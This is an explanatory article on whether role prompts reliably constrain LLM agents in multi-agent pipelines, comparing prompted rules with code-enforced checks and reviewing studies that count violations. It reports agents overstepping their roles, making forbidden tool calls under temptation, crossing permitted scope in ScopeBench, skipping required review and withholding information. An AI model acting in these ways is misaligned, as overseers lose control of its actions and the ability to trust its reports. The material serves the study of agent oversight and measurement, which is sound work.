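# Whether Role Prompts Reliably Constrain LLM Agents in Multi-Agent Pipelines

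## Role prompts and the pipelines they govern

A multi-agent pipeline is a program that divides a task among several agents and passes messages between them until the work is done. Most agents are large language models (LLMs), each with a name and a job, such as planning, writing code or criticising that code. Some are ordinary programs, such as a component that runs code. A developer describes an LLM agent's job in plain English in its system prompt, the block of instructions that the software places before the conversation whenever it calls the model. The role prompt is the part of the system prompt that states the agent's job and the accompanying rules. These rules can cover almost anything, including who speaks next, when code may run, which tools are off limits and who may stop the run.

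Developers split work among specialised agents because this sometimes works better than giving one agent every job. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AutoGen*, which introduced a framework for building such pipelines, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. Giving the safety check to a separate agent raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. However, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, note that the gains over single agents are often minimal. The pattern is nonetheless now part of ordinary software. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) reports that five ways of coordinating agents, including group chat, are now stable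 in the company's kits for Python and .NET.

### One turn, step by step

In a group chat all agents share one conversation, and a component called the orchestrator decides whose turn it is. Microsoft draws the arrangement as a star with the orchestrator in the middle. In AG2's *GroupChat*, a manual page for a framework that grew out of AutoGen, the orchestrator goes by the name of group chat manager, and a turn runs roughly like this:

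1. The orchestrator picks an agent. AG2 offers a fixed rotation, a random draw, a human's choice and, by default, a choice by an LLM. For the default, the software puts a request for the next speaker at the end of the conversation and sends it to the model. The model chooses on the basis of a short description of each agent; if the developer wrote none, the agent's system prompt stands in for it. A developer can also supply a transition graph, a coded list of which agent may follow which.
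2. The software assembles the chosen agent's input: that agent's own system prompt, the shared history, and the definitions of any tools it has. The other agents' role prompts are not in there. AG2 has an option that sends every agent's name and description to the whole group at the start, but without it an engineer agent has no information about the reviewer's instructions beyond what turns up in the conversation.
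3. The model returns either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments.
4. The software acts on the output. It adds a message to the history and sends it to the other agents, or it carries out the tool call. If the message contains code, the code just sits in the history until the orchestrator picks the code executor. In a tutorial that Microsoft wrote for the .NET version of AutoGen, the executor looks up the coder's latest message, cuts out whatever stands between the code markers and runs it, with no model involved. Finally the software checks whether to stop, because the run has reached its round limit or because some termination condition holds.

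The model only produces text. The surrounding software determines whether that text changes a file, sends a web request or stops the run. A rule can therefore act on either the model's input or the software that handles its output.

### The running example

Suppose a small pipeline has to write a script that totals a shop's sales by month, along with tests for it. The planner, engineer and reviewer are LLMs, and the code executor is an ordinary program. The orchestrator uses an LLM to pick the next speaker. The frameworks' own demonstrations use similar teams. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot with a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor, and the .NET tutorial has an admin, a coder, a reviewer and a runner.

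The developer wants five rules. The table lists each rule's short name, how it would be worded in a role prompt, and the component that would have to obey it.

| Rule | The sentence in the prompt | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Review order | "After the engineer posts code, the reviewer speaks next." | The orchestrator |
| Approval | "Run only code that the reviewer has approved." | The code executor |
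| Forbidden imports and network | "Do not import os, subprocess or socket. Never call the fetch_url tool." | The engineer |
| Comment only | "Comment on the engineer's code. Do not rewrite it." | The reviewer |
| Ending | "Only the planner may end the run, by writing RUN COMPLETE, and only after all tests pass." | The planner, every other agent, and the termination condition |

The right-hand column matters because it is easy to write a rule into the prompt of a component that cannot enforce it. For example, a developer might tell the reviewer "you speak after the engineer", but the software calls the reviewer's model only after the orchestrator has picked the reviewer. The instruction can affect the order only if the orchestrator's model receives it, for instance because the reviewer's system prompt doubles as its description.

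A prompt cannot make the code executor follow the approval rule, because the executor has no model to read it. In AG2's *Perform Research with Multi-Agent Group Chat*, the executor has a system message about executing the engineer's code and reporting the result, but the developer configured no LLM for it. The manager falls back on this message when choosing speakers, but the message does not constrain the executor. A line of settings does, by pointing the executor to the last three messages of the conversation. That line mentions neither the engineer nor the approval that, according to another agent's prompt, a human admin must give before any plan goes ahead. A program would also need approval in a form it can test, such as a flag or a fixed phrase from a particular sender.

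The engineer's model can write a forbidden import statement, but the import takes effect only when the executor runs the script. Similarly, the engineer requests a network tool call, but the software makes it. So for both halves of this rule, code could intervene before the action happens.

The comment-only rule is harder to define. A reviewer that quotes one line and shows how it should read could be commenting or rewriting. AG2's research team has a scientist agent whose prompt includes "You don't write code", and a program could roughly test that by looking for code blocks. The same test would constantly raise false alarms for a reviewer, which has good reason to quote code.

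The ending rule works only if the planner waits for the tests, the other agents avoid the closing phrase, and the termination condition checks who wrote it. In AG2's classroom example, a teacher agent is prompted to write "DONE!" once the lesson plan is good enough, and a line of Python checks whether the message contains those characters. A message reading "this is not DONE! yet" would also pass that check.

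### Prompted rules and enforced rules

A prompted rule changes how likely an output is. An enforced rule changes what an output can do.

An LLM draws its output *y* from a probability distribution that depends on the system prompt *s* and the history *h*. Call *F* the set of outputs that break the rule. Before the developer adds a sentence *r* to the prompt, the probability of a violation is P(*F* | *s*, *h*); afterwards it is P(*F* | *s* + *r*, *h*). If the sentence works, the second probability is lower, perhaps much lower. But nothing in the mechanism makes it zero, and it changes with *h*, which gets longer every turn. Enforcement leaves the distribution unchanged and has software check each output before acting on it. The software carries out *y* if it is not in *F* and returns an error if it is. The forbidden effect then has probability zero whatever the model writes, provided that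 the check recognises *F* correctly and cannot be bypassed.

Even a low violation rate adds up over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer imports a forbidden module in 1% of its turns, independently each time. Over 50 turns, the chance of at least one such import is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the executor blocks those modules, the engineer tries to import them just as often, but the script never gets them. These attempted violations may still slow or derail the work.

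Wu and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2023, between natural-language control and programming-language control, and their chess application includes both. Two LLM players converse and make moves. In one version, each player's prompt includes a sentence asking it to make sure that all moves are legal. In the other, a separate board agent checks every move against the rules of chess and returns an error for an illegal one, and the player must try again until its move is legal. Without the board agent, illegal moves disrupted the game. This was a demonstration rather than a measurement, and the models are now very old, so we can't infer from it how often a current model would make an illegal move. The board agent's check guarantees that every move on the board is legal, but not that it is the move the player meant, because the agent uses an LLM to translate the player's chatty message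 into chess notation before applying the rules.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues concede that LLMs do not follow every instruction perfectly and advise designers to build other mechanisms for when they don't. They also found that GPT-4 followed instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is consistent with the probability of compliance varying by model.

It is not always obvious whether a model or code enforces a pipeline's rules. In Microsoft's .NET tutorial, the runner is pure code, and its introductory message to the group says it will run code once the review is done. However, its program checks for a message from the coder with code in it, not for a review. The approval rule therefore depends entirely on the orchestrator's model, which has to read the introduction and hold the runner back until the reviewer has spoken. The tutorial's text also gives the admin agent the job of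 ending the conversation, but the admin has no system prompt, and a line in the main program ends the run when the runner sends a message containing the 39th Fibonacci number.

The tutorial's developer enforces the form of the reviewer's answers but relies on the model to get them right. The model must answer four yes-or-no questions about the coder's work, such as whether the code prints its result. Ordinary code then turns the answers into fixed sentences of feedback. If the model fails three times to supply the answers in the right form, the program stops with an error.

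A rule enforced in code can still be wrong. As printed, the runner's test for "no code available" is true whenever the conversation contains any message, so this runner would reject everything. A developer would notice that on the first run because it would happen every time, whereas a prompted rule that fails once in a hundred turns is much harder to catch.

Prompted rules can still be a reasonable choice. Each takes one sentence to write, they cover cases the developer did not foresee, and there may be no good way to test something like the comment-only rule in code. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers sometimes leave an instruction ambiguous on purpose, for flexibility, and have other agents handle the awkward cases.

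### How the rules came to sit in prompts

The use of role prompts in multi-agent pipelines took shape in 2023, in four frameworks that appeared within months of one another. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo talk to each other, one as a "user" who gives instructions and one as an "assistant" who carries them out. They prompted the agents only at the start, so the opening prompts had to contain every rule the agents were meant to follow. The researchers wrote many of these rules to prevent failures they had seen. They included "Never flip roles!" because the assistant sometimes began giving orders and the user followed them. They put a special end-of-task marker in the user's prompt because otherwise the two agents could go on thanking each other indefinitely.

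Role flipping still occurred in the conversations that Li and colleagues generated with these prompts. They also used code to end a conversation if the assistant issued an instruction, if the user issued none for three rounds, or if the conversation reached 40 messages.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the same prompting method in *ChatDev*, a simulated software company. Their system prompts list the agent's role, its tools, the communication protocol, the termination conditions and the behaviour to avoid. They fixed the order of work in code, as a chain from design through coding to testing with two agents talking at each stage, so the order of review does not depend on a prompt. When each conversation ends does depend on the prompts, unless it reaches a cap on the number of exchanges. Cemri and colleagues found the chief product officer agent ending a discussion without the chief executive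 agent's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success with GPT-4o. However, they describe this fix as a workflow change in one place and as better role specifications in another, so we cannot tell whether code or wording contributed to the increase.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives every role a name, a profile, a goal and a set of constraints, and its prompts include standard operating procedures, the step-by-step routines that human companies use. Here too, the software controls part of the agents' behavior. It lets an agent start work only when the documents that agent depends on have arrived in a shared message pool, and it allows the engineer at most three retries when its tests fail.

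AutoGen went further and let a model choose the next speaker. A developer could then write the rule for review order in natural language, but the model could fail to follow it.

CAMEL-AI, the group that maintains CAMEL, still lists "Never flip roles" among the framework's built-in prompt rules, and promises "zero-role-flip" collaboration in the heading above them.

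## How rule violations are defined and counted

Studies of the same pipeline can report very different violation rates. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on a collection of software requests and found role overstepping, meaning that an agent does work assigned to another, in 81% of cases. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same framework, model and collection and found it in 43% of tasks. Cemri and colleagues give a figure of 1.5% for agents that disobey their role. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded no use of a forbidden tool in 840 runs with GPT-5.6.

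Differences in models and rules explain part of this range. Much of the rest comes from what each study counted, and from whether it included blocked attempts and runs in which no agent could have broken the rule. Differences in detection method probably explain a large part of the gap between 81% and 43%.

### Turns, runs and tasks

An agent that follows a rule in 99% of its turns has a violation rate of 1% per turn. If turns are independent, it will break the rule at least once in about 45% of 60-turn runs (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

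Independence between turns is a strong assumption. With an average violation rate of 1% per turn, the agent could break the rule at every turn in 1% of runs and never in the others, leaving 99% of runs clean. If each run has 60 turns and none has more than one violation, the same average leaves only 40% clean. We can't tell from the per-turn rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

Yang and colleagues count a task once, however many times the agents they track overstep in it. Their 43% is 512 of 1,200 tasks, and those 512 tasks contained 987 separate pieces of work in which an agent overstepped. They also give rates by role for another set of 2,000 tasks. ChatDev's chief executive agent overstepped in 35.7% of those tasks and its test engineer in 0.7%. The average over all six roles is about 15%, so reporting that average would make overstepping in ChatDev look much rarer than reporting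 the share of tasks with any overstepping.

Some percentages are shares of problem reports rather than of runs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 944 reports about multi-agent systems, selected from 22,848 closed problem reports on GitHub. Shares of these reports help show what developers struggle with, but they are a poor guide to how often agents break rules because unnoticed violations go unreported.

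### Attempts and opportunities

If the engineer in the sales pipeline calls the forbidden fetch_url tool and the software refuses the call, only some studies count a violation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of 555 customer-service tasks, fails a run for any forbidden call, even one the tool rejected, but credits a required call only if it succeeds. *AgentBoundary* (2026) also treats a run as unsafe whether the agent proposes a forbidden side effect or carries it out. Xu and Wu's published counts, however, include only calls that the environment accepted.

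A study can reasonably count either attempted or completed violations, but the two counts measure different things. Where code blocks the tool, only the rate of attempted violations is evidence of whether the prompt works.

The choice of denominator can also obscure how often agents break a rule. The rule that the reviewer speaks after the engineer can be broken only in runs where the engineer posts code. If that happens in 20 runs out of 100, and the orchestrator skips the reviewer in 5 of them, the violation rate is 5% of all runs but 25% of the runs in which the rule applied. Banerjee and colleagues check whether each forbidden tool is reachable at all in the agent system they test, but whether the agent has the tool at a given turn still depends on its route.

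Xu and Wu's study shows how small the relevant denominator can become. To tempt the agent, they told it that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target. The message reached the agent in 483 runs, but the item in question was still open in only 30 of them. The tool was also available in the other runs, so they provide evidence about ordinary rule-keeping, but little about resistance to that particular temptation.

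In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 security tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by going outside the permitted scope, so every run gives the agent both an opportunity and a reason to do so. They therefore describe their violation rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route also exists.

### Silent violations

A silent violation is one that no agent reports and that the run's final result does not reveal. In the sales pipeline, the orchestrator might pick the code executor straight after the engineer, so that nobody reviews the code. The script still runs, the tests pass, the monthly totals are right and the planner ends the run. A developer who looks only at the totals has no reason to suspect that the review was skipped.

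Two studies of customer-service agents suggest that runs with correct results often contain rule violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports hidden faults in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and as many as 78% of a Mistral model's.

Both percentages cover only successful runs, so neither is an overall violation rate. In *Willful Disobedience*, 449 of the 723 violations across a larger set of Claude runs broke a single rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Breaking that rule may do no harm. *Beyond Task Completion* counts a success as faulty if it fails any of six checks, two of which concern the quality of the interaction rather than the procedure.

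### The Berkeley study of multi-agent failures

Most discussions of role disobedience cite the study by Cemri and colleagues, which introduced a classification of failures called MAST. To build it, six experts read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks and noted whatever went wrong, without using predefined categories. Three of the experts then independently labelled five transcripts per round for three rounds, and revised the definitions after each round to address their disagreements.

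By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They produced a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model label all 1,642 transcripts from the seven frameworks. Measured against the human labels, this LLM judge found 77% of the failures (recall), and 83% of its labels were right (precision). Its prompt included worked examples; without them, recall was 62%.

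The "disobey role specification" failure mode covers an agent that fails to keep to the responsibilities and constraints of its role. In one transcript, a HyperAgent navigator, whose job was to find the relevant code, also worked out a possible fix that nobody had asked for and failed to pass it on to the planner. The researchers labeled the transcript as both disobeying the role and withholding information. Violations of many rules in a role prompt would fall under other modes. Breaking the rule about when to end, for instance, would probably count as premature termination.

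The 1.5% figure for role disobedience is a share of all labelled failures, not of runs, although the chart's caption describes the percentages as the prevalence of each failure mode in the 1,642 transcripts. The 14 percentages add up to 100.05, even though a single run can have several labels and successful runs have some too. The counts that Cemri and colleagues give for two open models confirm that the percentages aren't shares of runs. Agents needlessly repeated steps in 327 of those models' 400 runs, which is already 19.9% of all 1,642, but the chart gives only 15.7% for step repetition.

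For the 400 runs we can work out both figures for role disobedience:

| Framework and model | Runs with the label, out of 100 | Share of all failure labels in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 | 1.4% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 | 0.5% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama-7b | 45 | 5.6% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7b | 12 | 2.1% |

CodeLlama's agents in ChatDev disobeyed their roles in almost half of their runs. Role disobedience is still a small share of the labels because those runs had many other failures, about eight per run. The four rows add up to 62 runs, 57 of them from CodeLlama-7b, so the judge labelled role disobedience in at least 3.8% of the whole collection, more than double the usual figure.

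The pooled figure also depends on old models. GPT-4o produced 721 of the transcripts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 323. The rest came from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the two open models. All of these were several generations behind by late 2026, when Banerjee and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study is therefore better evidence of which kinds of failure occur than of how often a current model disobeys its role.

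MAST's list of failure modes is also incomplete, as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with a longer list of 65 types and found that 63% of the failures it had collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Adding those types would lower every existing mode's share of failures, including the 1.5%, even if agents behaved the same. Later users of MAST have also changed the unit of counting. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies it only to failed runs and labels one main failure in each, along with any others present.

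### Programs, judges and similarity scores

The most repeatable detector is a program that searches the record of a run for a forbidden call or an unauthorised change, but it tests only what its developer thought to include. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only a check that compared the customer's final loyalty balance, 310 points, with the correct 155 caught the error.

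Small choices in such a program can greatly change the result. Zhou and colleagues' rates depend on a marker that ChatDev's agents write when they reach a decision. On one set of 500 test cases, Qwen2.5-7B had an overstepping rate of 46.4% under a strict reading of the marker's format and 67.0% under a relaxed one.

An LLM judge can handle rules that are hard to check with code. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o every role's description and one agent's work, and asked whether the agent had done another role's job. Under their instructions, a reviewer may suggest changes to code but oversteps by making them. In one example, the reviewer's list of suggestions was acceptable, but it then added a rewritten version of the program, which counted as overstepping. The judge's labels matched human labels in 96% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the role.

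Deciding which failure occurred is harder than answering one yes-or-no question. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 multi-agent failures, and all three chose the same set of categories in only 280. Their kappa was 0.574, below the 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues reached on a few transcripts after repeated discussion. In *ATBench* (2026), human annotators matched the final label for an unsafe run's failure mode 67.3% of the time on average, while the best model matched it 16.5% of the time.

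Caldwell and colleagues use a program and a judge to count violations. Each task hides a code behind the forbidden boundary, so an agent that submits the code must have crossed it. Counting these submissions gives a lower bound on violations, because an agent can cross the boundary without finding or submitting the code. A judge then reads the runs without a correct code. It flagged 331 further violations among 1,440 runs with a stated scope. People who audited its decisions found that it had missed none of 36 real violations but had flagged some runs that contained no violation.

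Zhou and colleagues also tried measuring the similarity between an agent's transcript and each role description. They turn every text into a vector and compute the cosine *s*ᵢⱼ between agent *i*'s transcript and role *j*'s description. A softmax then converts each agent's similarities into positive weights that sum to 1. If every agent resembled only its own role, the table of weights would be the identity matrix *I*. Their role clarity score is

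*C* = 1 / (1 + ‖softmax(*S*) − *I*‖),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect match scores 1. With two agents whose transcripts resemble both descriptions equally, all the weights are 0.5, the distance is 1 and the score is 0.5.

The score doesn't track violations well. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good role-keeping, overstepping fell from 46.4% to 10.6%, but the score dropped slightly, from 0.533 to 0.521. The score rose to 0.91 only when they added the similarity measure to the training objective, and overstepping was 8.4%, not much lower than before. This makes sense because a reviewer who rewrites a program uses much the same vocabulary as one who comments on it. A similarity score may be useful in training, but I would not read it as a violation rate.

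### Zeros and rare violations

Finding no violations only puts an upper limit on the violation rate. Xu and Wu's results include groups of 84 runs with no use of the forbidden tool. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 84 clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁸⁴. This falls to 5% when *p* is 3.5%, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 3.5%. For the 30 runs in which the temptation arrived in time, the same calculation gives 9.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean runs.

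Even the 3.5% limit may be too low for other office work. Each group of 84 runs consists of 14 tasks run six times each, and repeats of the same task may well give the same result. If they always did, the group would amount to 14 independent tests and the limit would be 19%.

False alarms inflate the count. The accuracy, precision and recall that Cemri and colleagues report for their judge imply that it wrongly applied a label in about 3% of the cases where the failure was absent. If agents broke a rule in 20 of 1,000 runs, a judge like this would catch about 15 of the violations and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 980 runs. The measured rate would be about 4.5% instead of 2%, and two thirds of the reported violations would be false. By the same reasoning, the 4 and 1 runs out of 100 for Qwen in the table above could all be false alarms, unless the judge is more accurate on role disobedience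 than on other failures.

False detections distort a violation count more when violations are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks a rule. A labeller that wrongly flags one in a thousand compliant items would then produce about as many false detections as true ones.

When violations are more common, false alarms and misses can cancel out in the total. Rehman and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 to pick out multi-agent problems from 500 GitHub issues. It flagged 110 and the human coders flagged 102, but they disagreed on 48 issues, which works out to 28 false alarms and 20 misses by the model.

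Researchers can correct for known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends

true rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is now the measured rate, *q*₁ is the share of real cases that the judge catches and *q*₀ is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. With *p* = 0.045, *q*₀ = 0.97 and *q*₁ = 0.77, this recovers the true 2%. Unfortunately, the answer is very sensitive to *q*₀. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 3%, the same measurement would correct to 0.7%, and it takes a large sample of human-checked innocent runs to tell those two rates apart.

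No formula helps when the detector never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders and must get explicit confirmation before placing one. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring sheet had no category for them and it recorded 113 under "brand voice". Even with the right category, the gate would not have flagged these problems, because its code responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

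## Rules about which agent speaks next

In the sales pipeline, the rule "After the engineer posts code, the reviewer speaks next" applies to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator uses a model to choose speakers, the rule is one sentence in a longer prompt, and the software must convert the model's reply into an agent's name. The reviewer can therefore lose its turn even when the model follows the rule, because the software may parse the reply incorrectly, or fail to parse it and use a default instead.

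### How a model picks the next speaker

For every selection, AG2 runs a small side conversation between the selecting model and a validator that checks its replies. The model receives:

1. an opening instruction, which begins "You are in a role play game" and gives each agent's name and description;
2. the conversation so far;
3. a closing instruction to pick the next role from a list of names and return only the role.

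The developer can put the review-order sentence in either of the two instructions or in the reviewer's description. Putting it in a role prompt is riskier, because AG2 shows the selecting model an agent's role prompt only if the agent has no separate description.

The validator counts the agents named in the reply. If there is exactly one, that agent speaks next. "Engineer has posted code, so Reviewer should go next" is a correct answer, but it names two agents, so AG2 sends a second request. This request includes tie-breaking rules: choose the agent the text is written as ("As the ..."), otherwise the one described as "next", otherwise the first one named. If the reply names no agent, the second request lists the acceptable names. By default, AG2 retries at most twice, then gives the turn to the next agent in the developer's list.

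AutoGen's equivalent, SelectorGroupChat, puts the agents' roles, names and conversation history into one prompt and gives the model up to three attempts to choose the next speaker, according to Microsoft's reference manual, *autogen_agentchat.teams*. If every attempt fails, the previous speaker goes again, or the first participant does if nobody has spoken yet.

Both designs have newer alternatives. AutoGen is in maintenance mode, and Microsoft directs new users to its Agent Framework. AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* carries a similar notice directing readers to version 1.0 of AG2.

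### Failed selections

The fallback does not depend on the rule. Suppose the developer listed the agents as planner, engineer, executor, reviewer. In AG2, a failed selection after the engineer's turn passes control to the executor, which runs the code before anyone has reviewed it. Listing the reviewer right after the engineer would make the default agree with the rule, with no drawback. In SelectorGroupChat, the same failure would make the engineer speak again.

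The conversation looks the same whether the model or the default chose the speaker. AG2 prints the selecting model's replies only if the developer turns that option on, and AutoGen records its fallback only as a warning in a log. AutoGen used to stop with an error when selection failed, but in 2025 its developers replaced the error with retries and a default, according to its change log. Fewer runs now crash, but a developer who depends on the speaking order no longer gets an obvious signal of the failure.

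A setting that looks like enforcement may only partly constrain the model. By default, SelectorGroupChat leaves the previous speaker off the list of candidates, but if the model names that agent anyway, Microsoft's software logs a warning and accepts the choice. The fallback has the same gap, according to *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback* (extrasmall0, 2026). If the model keeps failing to name another agent, the software returns the excluded one, which can then go on speaking indefinitely. The proposed fix, still unmerged in late April 2026, picks at random from the remaining agents. This would break the loop but could still skip the reviewer.

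Some failures depend more on how the prompt is laid out than on whether a model can follow a rule. In 2025 brettbourgeois reported, in *SelectorGroupChat leveraging Ollama model does not select speaker*, that Microsoft's AutoGen example failed to select a speaker with three models from the Llama 3 family, which had 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Another participant found that AutoGen was putting the conversation history inside the system message, which worked with GPT-4 but not with the Llama models. When the participant sent the history as a user message instead, the model picked a speaker. AutoGen's developers then made a similar change. They also put each agent's description on a single line and added a blank line between messages.

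I would be careful about calling such a failure disobedience, because the 70-billion-parameter model failed along with the smallest one, and the fix changed the layout of the prompt rather than the rule.

An older AutoGen bug report, *Possible Regression*, includes similar complaints from the winter of 2023–24, one of them about a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model running on a user's machine. An AutoGen maintainer replied that he expected group chat to "work poorly on everything but GPT-4", because its prompts were tuned to that model.

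A model can also name an agent that does not exist. Magentic-One, another Microsoft design, has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of progress and names the next speaker in it. zxh9813 (2025) ran it on a Llama 3 model with a single web-browsing agent called WebSurfer, and the orchestrator chose a "Human Analyst". Magentic-One treats an invalid name as an error, so the mistake was visible. AG2's manual does not specify what happens when a reply names a real agent that may not speak next. If the validator counts only eligible names, it would treat such a reply as naming nobody, which would lead to another request.

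Other frameworks let the current agent hand over to another by making a tool call. In a forum post titled *Help*, a user of one such framework, LangGraph Swarm, reports that Llama 4 Maverick wrote "transfer_to_tavily_agent()" as an ordinary message. The function name was correct, but the software apparently did not recognise the message as a tool call, and the run stopped.

### Choosing speakers in code

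AG2's simplest alternatives don't need a model to choose the next speaker. Round-robin selection goes through the agents in a fixed order. It satisfies the review rule if the reviewer comes right after the engineer, but it also calls the reviewer when the engineer has only asked a question. It also can't send faulty code straight back to the engineer. With random selection among four agents and no immediate repeats, the reviewer would follow the engineer a third of the time. In manual selection, a person chooses each speaker, which allows for judgement but makes an automated pipeline wait.

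A coded selection function is more flexible because its choice can depend on the latest message. In AG2's example of a research team, the function always picks the human admin after the planner speaks, and the engineer starts once the admin's message contains "Approve". If the engineer's message contains a Python code block, the executor speaks next; otherwise the engineer continues. After the code has run, the engineer gets another turn if the result contains "exitcode: 1"; otherwise the scientist speaks.

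The function applies these tests every time, even when they are wrong. The engineer's prompt permits Python or shell code, but the function checks only for Python. If the engineer posts a shell script, the function returns the turn to the engineer and the script never runs. If the admin wrote "I can't Approve this", the function would give the engineer the turn. When a program fails with exit code 2, the turn goes to the scientist as if the program had succeeded. A developer can reproduce these bugs with a test message and fix them permanently, which isn't possible with a model that occasionally skips the reviewer.

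Developers can also combine code with a model's choice. The function in Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* returns the planning agent after any other agent has spoken, and otherwise returns nothing, which leaves the decision to the model. AutoGen also accepts a function that narrows the list of candidates before the model chooses. AG2 has a similar filter built in. If a message requests a function call, the next speaker must be an agent that has that function, regardless of any review the prompts require.

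Controlling the order in which agents speak does not control what they do with their turns. In Microsoft's sample run with the coded function, the web search agent spoke when it should have, but it made two search calls in the same message even though its prompt limited it to one at a time.

Agents can also suggest who speaks next. *Text2Schema* (2025), which describes a pipeline for designing databases, warns that the order of speakers "can easily get out of control in group chat". The pipeline therefore puts a short list of possible successors in each agent's profile and lets the agent choose from it. If the agent chooses nobody, an LLM that administers the group decides.

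Any such scheme needs a reliable way to read the suggestion. The orchestrator in *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), a pipeline for mathematical reasoning, reads decisions only from sections with fixed headings, so an agent can discuss going back a step without causing the pipeline to do so. The orchestrator escalates a malformed decision, for example as a proposal to make a new plan, rather than guessing what the agent meant.

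### What a transition graph enforces

For the sales pipeline, a transition graph could look like this:

| After this agent | These agents may speak |
|---|---|
| Planner | Engineer |
| Engineer | Reviewer |
| Reviewer | Engineer, executor |
| Executor | Engineer, planner |

Four agents have 12 possible handovers from one agent to another, and this graph allows six. Only the reviewer can speak after the engineer, so the review order no longer depends on a model. The graph is stricter than the original rule, which applied only when the engineer posted code. The reviewer now speaks next even if the engineer has just asked the planner a question.

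The graph allows either the executor or the engineer to speak after the reviewer. The executor should speak if the reviewer approved the code and the engineer if not, but the graph doesn't include that condition. AG2 gives the selecting model the names of the allowed agents, and the model chooses between them based on the prompts and the conversation. It could pick the executor even after the reviewer rejected the code, and the graph would allow it.

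AG2's *FSM Group Chat* shows this division of labour in a counting game (FSM stands for finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states). Each agent adds one to the last number, up to 20. The graph allows either the critic or the executor to follow the engineer. The agents' prose descriptions set the condition. The executor speaks if the engineer's number is a multiple of 3, and the critic speaks otherwise. The planner follows the critic after a multiple of 5, and otherwise the engineer does. AG2 describes the graph and the prose as equally essential.

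In the one run printed there, with a GPT-4 model from November 2023, the orchestrator made 20 selections. The graph allowed only one agent in five of these. In the other 15, the model had a choice and followed the prose conditions every time. Guessing would achieve this about once in 33,000 runs, so the model was clearly using the conditions. But 15 correct choices are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% per choice, at 95% confidence and assuming independence. The framework's developers also chose to publish this run as a demonstration, and three lines of code could have applied its rule exactly.

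The conditions for who speaks next can be written in code instead of in a prompt. AutoGen's GraphFlow, which Microsoft labels experimental, follows an arrow in the graph only if the last message contains a given piece of text. In one of Microsoft's examples, "APPROVE" from a reviewer sends the work onwards and "REJECT" sends it back. No model selects the speaker, but the result still depends on the reviewer's wording, and a message such as "I can't APPROVE this, so REJECT" satisfies both conditions.

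*MetaAgent* (2025) instead uses a "condition verifier" to decide whether the pipeline should move on. The verifier can keep an agent at the same step and give it feedback, or send the work back to an earlier step if it finds a mistake there. It can check conditions that are hard to express as a text match, but the pipeline then depends on its judgement at each step.

As *StateGate* (2026) points out, a legal transition in the graph does not mean that the step before it is complete, and orchestration frameworks generally rely on the agent's own report that it is. In the sales pipeline, the graph allows the next transition whether the reviewer examined the code carefully or wrote "Looks fine" without examining it.

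### The team-leader example

A notebook for AutoGen version 0.2.3 applies a more complicated speaking rule to two teams. Team A has a leader, A1, and two members, A2 and A3. Team B has a leader, B1, and one member, B2. B2 has to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, but only A2 knows *x* and only A3 knows *y*.

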